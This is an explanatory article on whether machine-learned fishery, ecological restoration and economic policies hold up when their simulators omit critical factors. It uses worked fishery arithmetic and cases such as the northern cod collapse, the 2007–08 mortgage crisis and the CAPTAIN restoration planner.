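# Robustness of AI-guided ecological and economic policies to unknown unknowns

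## What AI-guided policies are and what an unknown unknown is

An AI-guided policy is a rule for managing an ecosystem or an economy that a machine-learning algorithm has found or helped to find. "Policy" has a narrower meaning here than in politics. It means a rule that maps what a manager observes about a system to an action, such as setting this year's catch limit or next year's carbon price. The algorithm usually searches for the rule by trial and error in a simulator, which is a computer model of the ecosystem or economy, because a manager can run only one trial a year on a real fishery and can't run any more if the fishery collapses.

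A simulator includes only what its builders put into it. A policy is robust to the extent that it still performs acceptably when the real system differs from the simulator. The difficult differences are factors that affect the outcome but that the simulator leaves out entirely. Researchers call these unknown unknowns.

### A fishery small enough to work by hand

Take a single fish stock of X tonnes. In a year it grows by

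rX(1 − X/K)

where K is the carrying capacity, the stock at which growth stops, and r is the yearly growth rate when fish are few and food is plentiful. Let K be 1,000 tonnes and r be 0.4. A stock of 100 tonnes then adds 36 tonnes in a year, and so does a stock of 900. Growth peaks halfway, at 500 tonnes, where the stock adds 100. Next year's stock is this year's stock plus the growth minus the catch.

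Suppose the fleet takes the same share h of the stock every year. The stock settles where growth equals catch, rX(1 − X/K) = hX, which gives X = K(1 − h/r) and a long-run yield of hK(1 − h/r). That yield is highest at h = r/2. With the numbers above, this means taking 20% a year, which gives the maximum sustainable yield of 100 tonnes a year from a stock of 500 tonnes. A fleet that takes 10% lands 75 tonnes a year from a stock of 750 tonnes, and a fleet that takes 30% lands the same amount from a stock of 250 tonnes. At 40%, the stock declines toward zero.

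A manager could run this fishery by a fixed quota, which is the same tonnage every year whatever the state of the stock. A constant harvest rate is the same share every year. Constant escapement leaves the same amount of fish in the water every year: the fleet takes whatever stands above a target after the year's growth, and nothing if the stock is below it. *Pretty darn good control* (2023) names constant escapement and constant harvest rates (there "constant mortality") as the most prominent of the classical approaches. Tuned to the model, all three rules yield 100 tonnes a year from a stock of 500. They part company once something knocks the stock off that level. Here is what each does when a bad year has left 400 tonnes:

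| Rule | Catch in year 1 (tonnes) | Stock after 1 year | Stock after 10 years | Total catch over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota of 100 tonnes | 100 | 396 | 338 | 1,000 |
| Constant harvest rate of 20% | 80 | 416 | 486 | 901 |
| Constant escapement of 500 tonnes | 0 | 496 | 500 | 896 |

The fixed quota looks best when judged on ten years of landings, but it wipes out the stock in year 22. Under the other two rules, the stock recovers because the catch responds to its size. Recovery is fastest under escapement, but that rule requires a closed season. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) uses a close variant of this fishery as its benchmark because a 1979 proof shows that constant escapement is optimal there, even when growth varies at random from year to year.

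### How a machine finds such a rule

To hand the problem to an algorithm, a modeller writes it as a Markov decision process. This has four parts. The states are the situations the system can be in (here, the size of the stock), and the actions are what the manager can do (the catch). The transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The reward, R(s, a), is a number that scores each step, for instance the tonnes landed or their value. A policy π picks an action for every state, a = π(s), and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward,

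E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where γ, at most 1, discounts rewards that come later. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A modeller who writes a fishery this way is therefore asserting that the stock size, and nothing else about the sea, determines the odds for next year.

Reinforcement learning is used when the equations are too complex to solve directly for the best policy. A program, called the agent, takes an action in a simulator, which returns a new state and a reward. Over thousands or millions of these steps, the algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high total rewards become more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, which makes it more flexible than the usual harvest rules. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024) compares such a network with a constant harvest rate,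 which has one parameter, and a precautionary rule, which has three: a maximum rate and two stock levels that determine when fishing is reduced.

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained an agent on the benchmark fishery without giving it access to the growth equation. Over 100 simulated runs, its total reward was indistinguishable from that of the optimal rule. However, it set quotas too low at large stock sizes, because the simulated stock seldom grew that large and the agent had little practice there. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues call this kind of algorithm model-free and present it as well suited to ecology, where the right equations are rarely known, provided that simulations of the possible mechanisms are available. The agent still depended on equations indirectly, since all its experience came from a simulator that somebody had written with them.

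### Known and unknown unknowns

Suppose the manager of the small fishery is unsure of r but thinks it lies between 0.3 and 0.5. This is a known unknown, an uncertainty that the model represents. The manager can work out its consequences in advance. Taking 20% a year yields about 67 tonnes if r is 0.3 and 120 tonnes if it is 0.5. An algorithm can also train on the whole range.

Now suppose that below 200 tonnes the fish are too scattered to find mates, so the stock shrinks even without fishing. No values of r and K make the growth formula do that, so training a policy on every combination of the two would still not expose it to such a stock. The threshold is an unknown unknown for that policy, even if a fisheries biologist knows about it, because the term describes what is missing from the model.

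Some omissions from a model can fall inside the uncertainty that the modeller has already allowed for. If a predator moves in and eats a tenth of the stock each year, growth becomes 0.4X(1 − X/1,000) − 0.1X, which is exactly 0.3X(1 − X/750). The fishery then behaves like one with no predator but a smaller r and a smaller K. A harvest rate of 20% now yields 50 tonnes a year where the manager expected 100, but a policy trained on wide enough ranges of r and K would have been ready for the change, even though nobody had thought of predators. Other omissions, like the mating threshold, fall outside any range of r and K.

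Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, did much to shape the problem as AI researchers now understand it. In 2015 he won a $200,000 grant to work on it from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on the risks of AI. The institute's project summary, *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation*, describes how AI moved from chess and theorem proving, where the program's world is perfectly known, to systems that, from the 1980s on, handled uncertainty with probabilities. The project aimed to deal with what those probabilities leave out, using algorithms that would detect unexpected changes, act cautiously, ask people for help, and rule out unsafe outcomes before maximising anything. The technical abstract also says that a system should monitor as many variables as possible, including ones its task does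 not seem to need, to catch unforeseen side effects, a principle that applies directly to ecology.

Dietterich then gave his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on this subject. The printed version, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), lists five things that a high-stakes system must withstand: mistakes by its operators, badly specified goals, cyberattack, errors in its model of the world, and aspects of the world that the model lacks. Dietterich distinguished the last two. An error is a place where the model is explicitly wrong, as when r is 0.3 and the model has 0.4. The need to prepare for unmodelled aspects is less obvious than the need to prepare for errors, but Dietterich argued that building a complete model instead is neither possible nor, given the data it would take, desirable. He also criticised the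 habit of posing every problem as optimisation, since an optimiser treats its objective as correct and often ends up at the edge of what the model allows, where the model is most likely to be wrong. This criticism applies to learned policies because optimisers of this kind produce them.

In his address, Dietterich listed robust optimisation, regularisation, risk-sensitive objectives and robust inference as approaches to known unknowns. For unknown unknowns, he listed detecting model failure, using causal models or portfolios of methods, and expanding the model. He called the list incomplete and its ideas a start.

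### A restoration planner in 2026

CAPTAIN (Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial INtelligence) is a program that learns where to protect or restore nature. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, November 2026) describes a version that plans restoration for both carbon and threatened species.

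Its training world is a grid of 128 by 128 cells, each about 25 kilometres across. The coastline, elevation and climate come from part of Central and South America, while the plant species, the damage and the costs are artificial and change from run to run. Each cell has a level of disturbance between 0 and 1, which stands for farming, logging, roads and the like, and a price for removing it. Each species has a capacity in each cell, and its numbers change at every step by one formula:

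new number = old number × (1 − sensitivity × disturbance) × growth + arriving seeds, up to the cell's capacity

The agent receives sixteen numbers for every cell, covering the disturbance in and around the cell, the carbon that the cell and its neighbourhood could regain, counts of species by extinction risk, counts of species that no restored cell yet contains, and the cost. A small neural network, with hidden layers of three and two nodes, uses these numbers to rank the cells, and the program restores the top 100 at each step. After 30 steps, it has restored 3,000 cells, about 30% of the land, a share chosen to mimic the restoration target in the Kunming-Montreal biodiversity agreement.

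The reward is a weighted sum of carbon regained, biodiversity and money saved. The biodiversity part grows with the share of each species' population that lives in restored cells, and a Critically Endangered species has 64 times the weight of a species of Least Concern. Silvestro and colleagues trained five policies, all with a weight of 0.5 on money saved and each with a different split of the other 0.5 between carbon and biodiversity. In 100 simulated worlds, the carbon-only policy increased net carbon by 24% on average and lowered the extinction risk of 30% of the species. Moving 0.1 of the weight from carbon to biodiversity raised the share of species with lowered extinction risk to more than 70%. Simple ranking rules, such as restoring the cells with the most threatened species per unit of cost, did substantially worse than the trained networks.

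The team then used real data on some 3,800 tree and shrub species in the Atlantic Forest of South America. Because the policies had performed less consistently outside the region they were trained on, the team first trained them further on these data. The carbon-only plan captured about 70 tonnes of carbon per hectare and left 42 to 55 species without protection. A plan with equal weights captured 54 to 59 tonnes per hectare and left 3 to 16 species without protection.

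Silvestro and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model. Restoration removes all disturbance at once. The model does not track plant age, so carbon may build up faster than it would in a real forest. Land use serves as a proxy for disturbance, and travel time, elevation and crop values as proxies for costs. Where nothing is restored, the forest stays in equilibrium, with no change in threats. Because measurements were not available, they drew growth rates and sensitivity to disturbance at random and ordered them by plant type.

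They also tested how much some of this matters. Over 30 runs with fresh draws for the missing values, the cells chosen by the carbon policy overlapped by 94% and those chosen by the biodiversity policy by 74%. Random errors in the carbon and cost figures reduced the lowest overlap to 51%. These tests are useful, but they cover only known unknowns, because every run keeps the formula above and changes only the numbers in it. In that formula no species affects another, so a shrub cannot crowd out a seedling and a tree cannot suffer from the loss of its pollinator. Redrawing the growth rates cannot show whether such interactions would change the map.

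### Advice, so far

CAPTAIN does not decide anything. Silvestro and colleagues call the Atlantic Forest run a proof of concept and leave the choice of sites to people, who have to weigh the wishes of Indigenous and local communities, political commitments and the supply of seedlings. Its makers were as modest after an earlier trial with data from Madagascar: in The Conversation's *We built an AI tool to help set priorities for conservation* they wrote that they hoped it could guide planning. (Four of the eight authors of the 2026 paper co-founded Captain Technologies, so they have an interest in its being used.)

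Fisheries management has come closer to letting AI make a real decision. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues tested their trained agent retrospectively on Argentine hake. For 1986 to 2014, it would have set catches much lower than the real ones and eventually closed the fishery. Nobody can say whether the stock would have recovered. Carruthers (2021), in *Training an A.I. CMP for Atlantic Bluefin Tuna*, went further and proposed a neural-network rule as a candidate for setting actual catch limits. Through supervised learning, which trains a network on examples with known answers, two networks learned from 41,472 simulated futures to estimate the tonnage of tuna on each side of the Atlantic from catches and abundance indices. The rule then set catches at a fixed share of the estimated tonnage. In simulation, it adapted catches to the state of the stock better than the conventional candidates did.

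The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) did not adopt the neural network. None of the four candidates it still listed in 2022 was a neural network, though one was a simpler formula by Carruthers. NOAA Fisheries' *U.S. Leadership at ICCAT Contributes to Adoption of Historic Management Procedure* (2022) reported that the commission adopted its first management procedure for Atlantic bluefin that November. According to ICCAT's *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna MSE* (2026), a summary page labelled "Generated by ChatGPT", the procedure averages ten abundance indices, smooths them over three years and applies a fixed harvest rate. The rule behind the catch limits therefore resembles the one in the second row of the table above.

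The hake agent, the tuna networks and CAPTAIN have only been used to give advice, though some agency may already let a learned policy set a quota, a tax or the boundary of a reserve. Carruthers, who proposed the tuna networks, urged caution because they had been trained on the same models that would be used to test them. In some of those models, the number of young fish shifts in the tenth year. A shift in the twentieth year is just as plausible, and he warned that the networks might not perform well after one.

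## Why models of ecosystems and economies leave out variables that matter

A modeller can repair the omission that worried Carruthers by adding simulated futures in which the number of young tuna shifts in the twentieth year. Several obstacles make it doubtful that even patient modellers could repair every omission this way, and only some of them shrink as data accumulate.

### Nobody can list every cause and effect

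AI researchers ran into this problem decades ago, when they tried to write down everything a program must know before it acts. They called the impossibility of listing every precondition of an action the "qualification problem". A car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but it also needs to have no potato in its tailpipe, a stock example that Dietterich repeats. The "ramification problem" is the impossibility of listing every consequence of an action.

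A catch limit will hold a fish stock steady only if the fish find food and avoid disease, and the fleet reports what it lands. The limit also affects more than the number of fish left in the water. *Learning from History* (1996), a report by the Fisheries Resource Conservation Council, which advised Canada's fisheries minister, describes an example from the Barents Sea. Capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed there in 1985, and Norwegian scientists suspected that adult cod then turned to eating young cod. Surveys had found very large numbers of newly hatched cod in 1984–1986, yet those generations ended up smaller than average. If the scientists were right, a rule that spares adult cod in years like those also leaves more of them to eat the young.

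Williams and Brown (2023) point out in *Four conservation challenges and a synthesis* that any model of an ecosystem leaves out more detail than it includes. Most of that detail doesn't affect which catch limit is best for a fishery. An omission does harm when the missing variable is critical, meaning that including it would change which action is best. This becomes likely over a long horizon. Suppose a model leaves out 100 factors, and each has an independent 1% chance of becoming critical within 30 years. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Yet a modeller who considered any one of these factors alone could reasonably leave it out.

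### Richer models need data that nobody has

Dietterich's objection to including as many variables as possible is that a learned model's error rate rises roughly in proportion to its complexity divided by the amount of training data. Ecological models quickly become more complex as species are added. A standard model of n interacting species has n + n² numbers to estimate, because it needs a growth rate for each species and a coefficient for the effect of each species on every species, including itself. T years of surveys covering all the species supply nT observations, or T/(n + 1) for each number. With 40 years of surveys, that is 20 observations per number for one species and fewer than four for ten species. Getting back to 20 with ten species would take 220 years of surveys.

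Northern cod, which live off Newfoundland and Labrador, are among the most closely studied fish in the world. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) lists trawl surveys from 40 of the years since 1983, a long record by the standards of ecology. The capelin series it lists starts in 1985 and has no data for 1993 to 1995, when cod were dying at extraordinary rates.

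Running a simulator for a million simulated years doesn't add observations of the real system, because the data describe only the simulator. Pooling records from similar stocks and studying diet and growth in the laboratory do help, so the shortage of real data can be reduced with effort. A modeller can also add only the few species that matter most, but must already know which ones those are. The record is often not enough to identify them, because different candidate models can fit the data equally well, which Malchow and Hartig (2026) call "equifinality" in *Calibration, Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis of Complex Ecological Models*.

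### A variable that never moved leaves no trace

More data of the same kind are no help with a factor that stayed constant throughout the record. Suppose that growth in the small fishery depends on the temperature of the water, Z, in degrees:

r = 0.4 − c(Z − 8)

If the sea stayed at 8 degrees in every recorded year, r was 0.4 whatever the value of c, so the record fits a c of 0 exactly as well as a c of 0.05. Another thousand years of data at 8 degrees would not help to choose between them. If the sea then warms by two degrees, r stays at 0.4 with a c of 0 but falls to 0.3 with a c of 0.05. A modeller who had included temperature would have found that it did not improve the fit and, by the usual standards, would have removed it.

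Derbyshire and Aven (2026) argue in *Looking for a Straw in a Haystack* that there will always be a gap between what risk assessors can conceive and what can happen. One of their reasons is that something that later proves important may leave no empirical trace today. They also point to the delay before anyone notices that the world has changed.

Forecasting beyond the record is sometimes possible. Bray and Wang (2020), in *Forecasting unprecedented ecological fluctuations*, used regularities in long records of plankton, shoreline molluscs and forests to predict population extremes larger than any in the historical data. However, these were extreme values of quantities that people were already counting. For temperature, a biologist could estimate c in a tank. Constants that nobody thinks of as variables are harder to account for. For example, according to the FRCC, older boats could not fish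 in certain places, seasons and weather, which gave the fish natural refuges that may have prevented long collapses. Anyone who fitted a growth rate to data from those years was treating the benefit of the refuges as a property of the fish.

### Species evolve and people invent things

The refuges disappeared when owners replaced wooden trawlers with steel and fibreglass ones that carried electronics for navigating accurately and finding fish. An invention is harder to anticipate than a change in temperature, because anyone who could describe an invention well enough to simulate it would already have done much of the inventing. *Out of sight but still in mind* (Derbyshire and Aven, 2024) draws on the economist G. L. S. Shackle's view that new knowledge changes what is possible as well as what is likely. Its example is the coronavirus vaccines, which raised new questions, such as how many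 people would agree to have them.

Modellers can still allow for gradual improvements in fishing technology without predicting each one. For example, they can assume that a fleet's catching power grows by 2% a year, which doubles it in 35 years. This turns part of the problem into a known unknown, but it doesn't account for inventions that do something new, like opening up the refuges to fishing.

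Fishing can make fish evolve in ways that undermine a harvest rule. Nets that catch the largest fish favor fish that mature young and small, so over generations fishing changes the growth rate used to set the catch. Northern cod matured at younger ages during their collapse, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada, but they were also thin, so a food shortage might explain some of the change. A manager with a five-year plan can ignore evolution, but a fish that breeds at age five goes through ten generations in 50 years.

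### People respond to the policy

In economics, a policy can itself change a variable that the model leaves out. Robert Lucas, an economist at the University of Chicago, made this argument, now called the Lucas critique, in 1976. Governments at the time compared policies using equations fitted to past data. The coefficients in those equations, θ, summarised how people had behaved under the old policy. A new policy gives people reasons to behave differently, so θ is a function of the policy, θ(λ), and a modeller who holds it fixed will get the effects of a policy change wrong.

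The usual illustration is the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that, in per cent,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose inflation has stayed near 2% for decades and everyone expects 2%. In the data, each extra point of inflation reliably comes with half a point less unemployment. An algorithm trained on a model of those data would find that raising inflation to 6% lowers unemployment from 5% to 3%. This works until people come to expect 6% inflation. Unemployment then returns to 5%, while inflation remains at 6%. The model omitted expected inflation, which had no visible effect in the data because it had been constant until the policy changed it.

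Lucas wanted economists to model the preferences and technology behind people's choices and derive behaviour from them. A simulator whose artificial workers learn to respond to taxes partly does this. But the workers can respond only in ways the builder allowed. If they can change their hours but cannot emigrate, the simulator will never show a tax driving people abroad.

The economist Morten Tabor thinks Lucas's remedy leaves the main difficulty in place. In *Fixed Models in a Changing World*, Tabor objects that most models in macroeconomics and finance still have a fixed structure, in which all change comes from random shocks with fixed probabilities. Even a model that switches between booms and busts draws on a fixed list of regimes. After the financial crisis, unemployment rose but inflation fell less than the Phillips curve predicted. When unemployment dropped in the 2010s, inflation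 stayed low. Economists mostly responded by adding mechanisms to the model, such as expectations that adjust slowly. Tabor accepts that these may play a part but notes that researchers who look for structural breaks in the curve often find several.

Lucas's argument does not establish how strongly people will respond, and a small change to a familiar tax may affect behaviour very little. The argument applies most strongly to policies unlike any in the record, and an algorithm is most likely to propose such policies if its builders hope to improve on what governments already do.

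Fishing fleets respond to policy too. When Canada extended its fishing limit to 200 miles in 1977, it shut out foreign trawlers, and managers planned for a moderately efficient domestic fleet that would take about 20% of the commercial stock each year. Catch rates rose as the fish recovered. Owners borrowed to build better boats, and the loans gave them a reason to fish harder. According to the FRCC, fishing mortality rose through most of the 1980s, although quotas were meant to control it, and eventually reached about four times the natural rate.

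### Optimisation makes an omission worse

An optimiser looks for the policy with the highest score in the model, and a policy can score highly because it is good or because the model overestimates it. Suppose an algorithm compares 100 policies, each of which would really yield 75 tonnes a year, and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10 tonnes. The highest-scoring policy will then have a predicted yield of about 100 tonnes on average, or about 114 tonnes if the algorithm compares 10,000 policies. Comparing more policies increases the overestimate, because the real yield is still 75 tonnes.

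Optimisation also uses up any slack in the system. In the small fishery, the stock can grow by at most 100 tonnes a year. A fixed quota of 99 tonnes therefore catches less than the stock can sustain, and a quota of 101 eventually wipes it out. The best fixed quota is 100, which is at the kind of edge that Dietterich warned about.

Now let a predator arrive that the model does not contain. This one eats a quarter of each year's growth, mostly young fish, which cuts r from 0.4 to 0.3 and leaves K at 1,000. Growth is at most 75 tonnes a year, and the fleet keeps taking 100:

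| Year | Stock at start (tonnes) | Growth | Catch | Stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 75 | 100 | 475 |
| 2 | 475 | 75 | 100 | 450 |
| 3 | 450 | 74 | 100 | 424 |
| 4 | 424 | 73 | 100 | 397 |
| 5 | 397 | 72 | 100 | 369 |
| 6 | 369 | 70 | 100 | 339 |
| 7 | 339 | 67 | 100 | 306 |
| 8 | 306 | 64 | 100 | 270 |
| 9 | 270 | 59 | 100 | 229 |
| 10 | 229 | 53 | 100 | 182 |
| 11 | 182 | 45 | 100 | 127 |
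| 12 | 127 | 33 | 100 | 60 |
| 13 | 60 | 17 | 77 | 0 |

The decline speeds up because a smaller stock grows less, and it is hard to detect at first. After one year the stock is 5% below the model's prediction. By comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the 2026 estimate of the spawning stock of northern cod, 542,000 tonnes, runs from 22% below the estimate to 28% above it. The stock in the table does not fall 22% below its starting point until the fifth year. Landings do not reveal the decline either, because they stay at 100 tonnes for twelve years.

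How much damage the wrong model does depends heavily on the form of the rule. Constant escapement of 500 tonnes, tuned to the same model, would have yielded 75 tonnes a year indefinitely, and its total catch would have passed the quota's in the 18th year. A 20% harvest rate would have settled at 67 tonnes a year. Both rules would have worked without anyone knowing about the predator, because their catches rise and fall with the stock. The stock would have survived even a fixed quota of 70 tonnes, but an optimiser would not have selected that quota because it was 30% below the best catch under the model.

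### Northern cod

Grey seals on the eastern Scotian Shelf, off Nova Scotia, probably ate a greater weight of cod in 1992 than the fishery landed. Most of the cod they ate, by weight, was under 45 centimetres long. The Fisheries Resource Conservation Council (FRCC) warns that this estimate is rough, because researchers had sampled the seals' diet only in some seasons and places. Stock assessments at the time generally assumed that the natural death rate was the same every year.

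The best-known collapse happened further north, where catches of northern cod were 810,000 tonnes in 1968 and Canada had to close the fishery in 1992. Assessments assumed that fish would keep growing as they had in the recent past, but through the 1980s the weight of cod at each age fell steadily in every stock north and east of Halifax. Then capelin collapsed in 1991. Fisheries and Oceans Canada now estimates that the natural mortality rate, M, of cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. Since the share of fish that survive natural causes for a year is e⁻ᴹ, the share that died of them rose from less than a third a year to 92%.

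Researchers have argued ever since about how much of the collapse was due to natural causes. Early on, assessment biologists blamed a jump in natural mortality. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, set out to test that conclusion because it assumed that errors in survey estimates were independent. Myers became a leading advocate of the view that overfishing was the cause. In such models, natural mortality is whatever mortality remains after analysts account for fishing, so discarded and unreported fish can inflate it. Other critics blamed reliance on commercial catch rates, which can stay high while skippers are still finding the last shoals. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* cautions, however, that researchers have not validated every lesson drawn from the case. On any of these accounts,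 the assessments treated something as constant when it was changing, whether the fish's growth, their natural mortality, or the relation between catch rates and the number of fish.

*Ecological surprise* (Filbee-Dexter, Pittman and colleagues, 2017) describes two surprises, the collapse of the cod stock and its failure to recover quickly once fishing stopped. Managers had expected a quick recovery, but their plans had not allowed for feedbacks that kept the number of young cod low in an ecosystem now dominated by invertebrates. About 35,000 fishers and plant workers felt the effects. Yet many fishers and scientists who worked closely with the stock partly knew what the managers' models lacked. They had warned of trouble and were not surprised by the collapse.

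Canada lifted the moratorium in 2024 and raised the quota by 55% in June 2026. The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) announced that the stock was in the healthy zone for the first time since the closure. The assessment model now includes capelin, which account for most of the estimated natural mortality since 2010. This progress took more than 30 years, but the three-year projections keep capelin at their average level for 2024–26 because nobody can predict them well, and the causes of the largest swings in mortality are still not fully understood. Catches have also gone up without fishers returning more of the tags that scientists attach to fish. Nobody can explain this new anomaly, and the analysts have dropped the tagging data since 2020 to keep the model stable.

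### Mortgages in 2007 and 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled American home loans into securities and cut the bundles into slices. Losses fell on the bottom slice first, so the top slice lost money only if a large share of the loans failed. Investors relied on models, including those of the credit rating agencies, to estimate how likely that was. That likelihood depends mainly on whether loans fail together.

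Suppose 100 loans each have a 5% chance of default, and the top slice of the pool loses money if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that loss is about 1 in 50 million. Now add one variable, a 5% chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, and suppose each loan has a 43% chance of default if prices fall and a 3% chance if they do not. Each loan's overall chance of default is still 5%, but the top slice now loses money about 1 time in 20.

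The models used before the crisis did allow for some correlation. Their builders estimated it largely from decades in which national house prices had hardly ever fallen, so the data contained little evidence of what a nationwide fall would do. Prices began to fall across the country in 2006, eventually dropping by about a quarter, and many of the highest-rated slices failed. Lucas's problem also arose. Because the securities sold so easily, lenders granted loans they would once have refused, and the old default rates no longer applied to the new borrowers.

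A fall in house prices is an ordinary possibility, and a few investors made fortunes by betting on one. Derbyshire and Aven (2024) list the credit crunch among events that should not have come as a surprise. They use the term "unknown knowns" for things that somebody knows but the people assessing the risk do not, and it fits this case and much of the cod case. These omissions are easier to reduce than the others because asking more people can reveal them.

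### How common surprises are

People remember the cod and mortgage collapses because they were disasters, so these cases do not show how often models miss something critical. *Understanding and predicting ecological dynamics* (Doak and colleagues, 2008) surveyed well-established field ecologists about substantial, unanticipated changes in species abundance caused by processes nobody had suspected, which is close to the definition of an unknown unknown. Most had seen at least one in their careers. Even one per career is a meaningful rate, because a career lasts about as long as a forest restoration plan and a field ecologist follows only a few systems closely.

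*DataVersify*, a paper on teaching students to work with data, reports a much higher figure. In preliminary results from a national survey, most biologists estimated that up to 40% of their research outcomes are unexpected. That figure includes every hypothesis that fails for an ordinary reason, so it is weak evidence about missing variables. *Weak and inconsistent associations between birch-feeding insects and pollution levels* provides a more direct test. Researchers tracked insects around two industrial towns from 1988 to 2025, while emissions fell and the climate warmed. The data supported only a handful of the predictions derived from earlier work, and the overall number of insects unexpectedly did not change.

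Planners also cannot assume that simple ecosystems are safer. An experiment by Limberger, Daugaard and colleagues, reported in *Mixed Evidence for Species Diversity Affecting Ecological Forecasts*, suggests that diverse ecosystems are not necessarily harder to forecast, and that diversity may even buffer them against surprises when conditions change. Heavily fished or farmed systems could therefore be less predictable than their short species lists suggest.

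This evidence supports treating a surprise over several decades as normal, but it isn't enough to estimate a rate, such as critical omissions per model per decade. Filbee-Dexter and colleagues define a surprise as a gap between what people expected and what the ecosystem did, and they note that nobody has a unit for measuring it.

### Can a probability stand in for what is missing?

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can put odds on the outcomes, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Milton Friedman thought the distinction was invalid, and argued in his textbook *Price Theory* that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. He was following the statistician Leonard Savage, who had proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility under some set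 of probabilities.

There are good arguments for Friedman's side. A manager has to set some quota, and any quota implies a bet. Over 30 years, a fixed quota of 70 tonnes a year yields 2,100 tonnes with or without the predator. A quota of 100 tonnes yields 3,000 tonnes without the predator and 1,277 if it arrives at the start. A manager who cares only about landings and chooses 70 is therefore acting as if the predator were more than 52% likely. If the manager declines to name a probability, the bet is still there but is harder to criticise. A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in, can also admit to not having thought of everything by reserving some probability, say 5%, for "something else". Surveys like Doak's give a rough reason for making that reserve larger than zero.

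Derbyshire and Aven agree that an assessor can give any event a probability, but they warn that the number may mean very little, or mislead, without a judgement of how much knowledge supports it. They recount in their 2026 paper that Savage's theory describes a "small world", in which the decision-maker has listed every action and its consequence in every possible state, and that Savage recognised that some decisions do not fit into one.

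The trouble with "something else" is that it has no consequences listed. Call the reserve ε. The expected value of an action a is

(1 − ε) V(a) + ε W(a)

where V(a) is its value if the model is right and W(a) is its value if something else happens. If W is the same for every action, the reserve drops out and the model's favourite still wins. The reserve changes the decision only through differences in W between one action and another, and its size carries no information about those. A new predator would favour a lower quota. The loss of a competitor might favour a higher one.

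A planner can at least work out how much the reserve could matter by assuming that "something else" is as bad as possible for the quota of 100, which then yields no catch and destroys the stock, while the quota of 70 still yields its full 2,100 tonnes. With a reserve of 5%, the lower quota gains 0.05 × 2,100 = 105 tonnes in expectation and loses 0.95 × 900 = 855 tonnes. The reserve changes the decision only if the survival of the stock is itself worth at least 15,000 tonnes of fish, or 150 years of full catches. Some people would value it that highly, but the 5% reserve does not help to settle that question of values.

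The weight reserved for "something else" can also fall when it should rise. Williams and Brown give the standard Bayesian rule for updating, in which each model's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability it assigned to what then happened. "Something else" therefore needs a prediction, and the natural choice is a vague one, in which next year's stock is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000 tonnes. Suppose the fishery model predicts next year's stock with a standard deviation of 20 tonnes, and the unseen predator pushes the stock about 25 tonnes below the prediction every year. The model is wrong, but its predictions are close enough that it assigns the observed stock a much higher probability than the vague alternative does. The weight on "something else" falls from 5% to 0.6% after one year and to 0.06% after two, even though the stock is heading for zero.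 Checking whether the model's errors are repeatedly in the same direction would be a better way to detect the problem.

A Bayesian can correctly reply that the reserve should be less vague. Someone who has studied cod may believe that most of the things that could go wrong would do less damage to a large stock than to a small one, and less under a rule that adjusts the catch to the size of the stock than under a fixed quota. That belief gives the planner some information about W, and so about which quota to choose. But it comes from knowledge of fisheries, and a planner who has it can use it whether or not Friedman was right about the probabilities.

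## Choosing and building the models a policy learns from

A policy has to learn from some model, however incomplete, and the obvious choice is the one that forecasts best. A sound way to find it is to have each candidate predict next year's stock, then grade the prediction against the count with a "proper" scoring rule, under which no forecast scores better on average than the true model's. Because the models were not fitted to these counts, this also guards against overfitting, in which a model matches old data by fitting their noise.

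### A better forecast can give a worse policy

Boettiger (2022), in *The Forecast Trap*, built two simulated fisheries in which this procedure picks the wrong model. In the first, striped bass and cormorants both eat three competing species of herring. The manager counts only the bass and the cormorants, and must fix the fishing effort for bass and for herring at the start. Half of the manager's score comes from conserving cormorants, and a quarter comes from each of the bass and herring harvests.

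The manager has two models, both consistent with the limited historical data. Both lump the herring into one species. Model A otherwise represents the food web correctly, while Model B also omits that bass eat herring and oversimplifies how cormorants depend on herring. Model A accurately forecast both predators well into the future, including the decline that its own best plan caused. Model B overestimated bass and underestimated cormorants, and the real numbers fell well outside its predicted range. Yet the best plan under Model A achieved only 38% of the attainable score, while the best plan under Model B achieved nearly all of it.

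The second fishery has one species and is simple enough to show why this happens. An earlier draft, *The Forecast Trap* (2021), gives the equations, which match the scale of the small fishery if one unit of stock is 100 tonnes. Models 1 and 2 both use the familiar formula rX(1 − X/K). In Model 1, r is 2 and K is 1,600 tonnes. In Model 2, r is 0.5 and K is 1,000 tonnes. The real fish follow a different curve, 0.002x⁴(1 − x/10), where x is the stock in hundreds of tonnes. Leaving out random variation, yearly growth in tonnes is as follows (the last column will matter shortly):

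| Stock left after fishing | True growth | Model 1 | Model 2 | Same formula, r = 0.25, K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tonnes | 63 | 688 | 125 | 63 |
| 800 tonnes | 164 | 800 | 80 | 40 |
| Growth peaks at a stock of | 800 | 800 | 500 | 500 |

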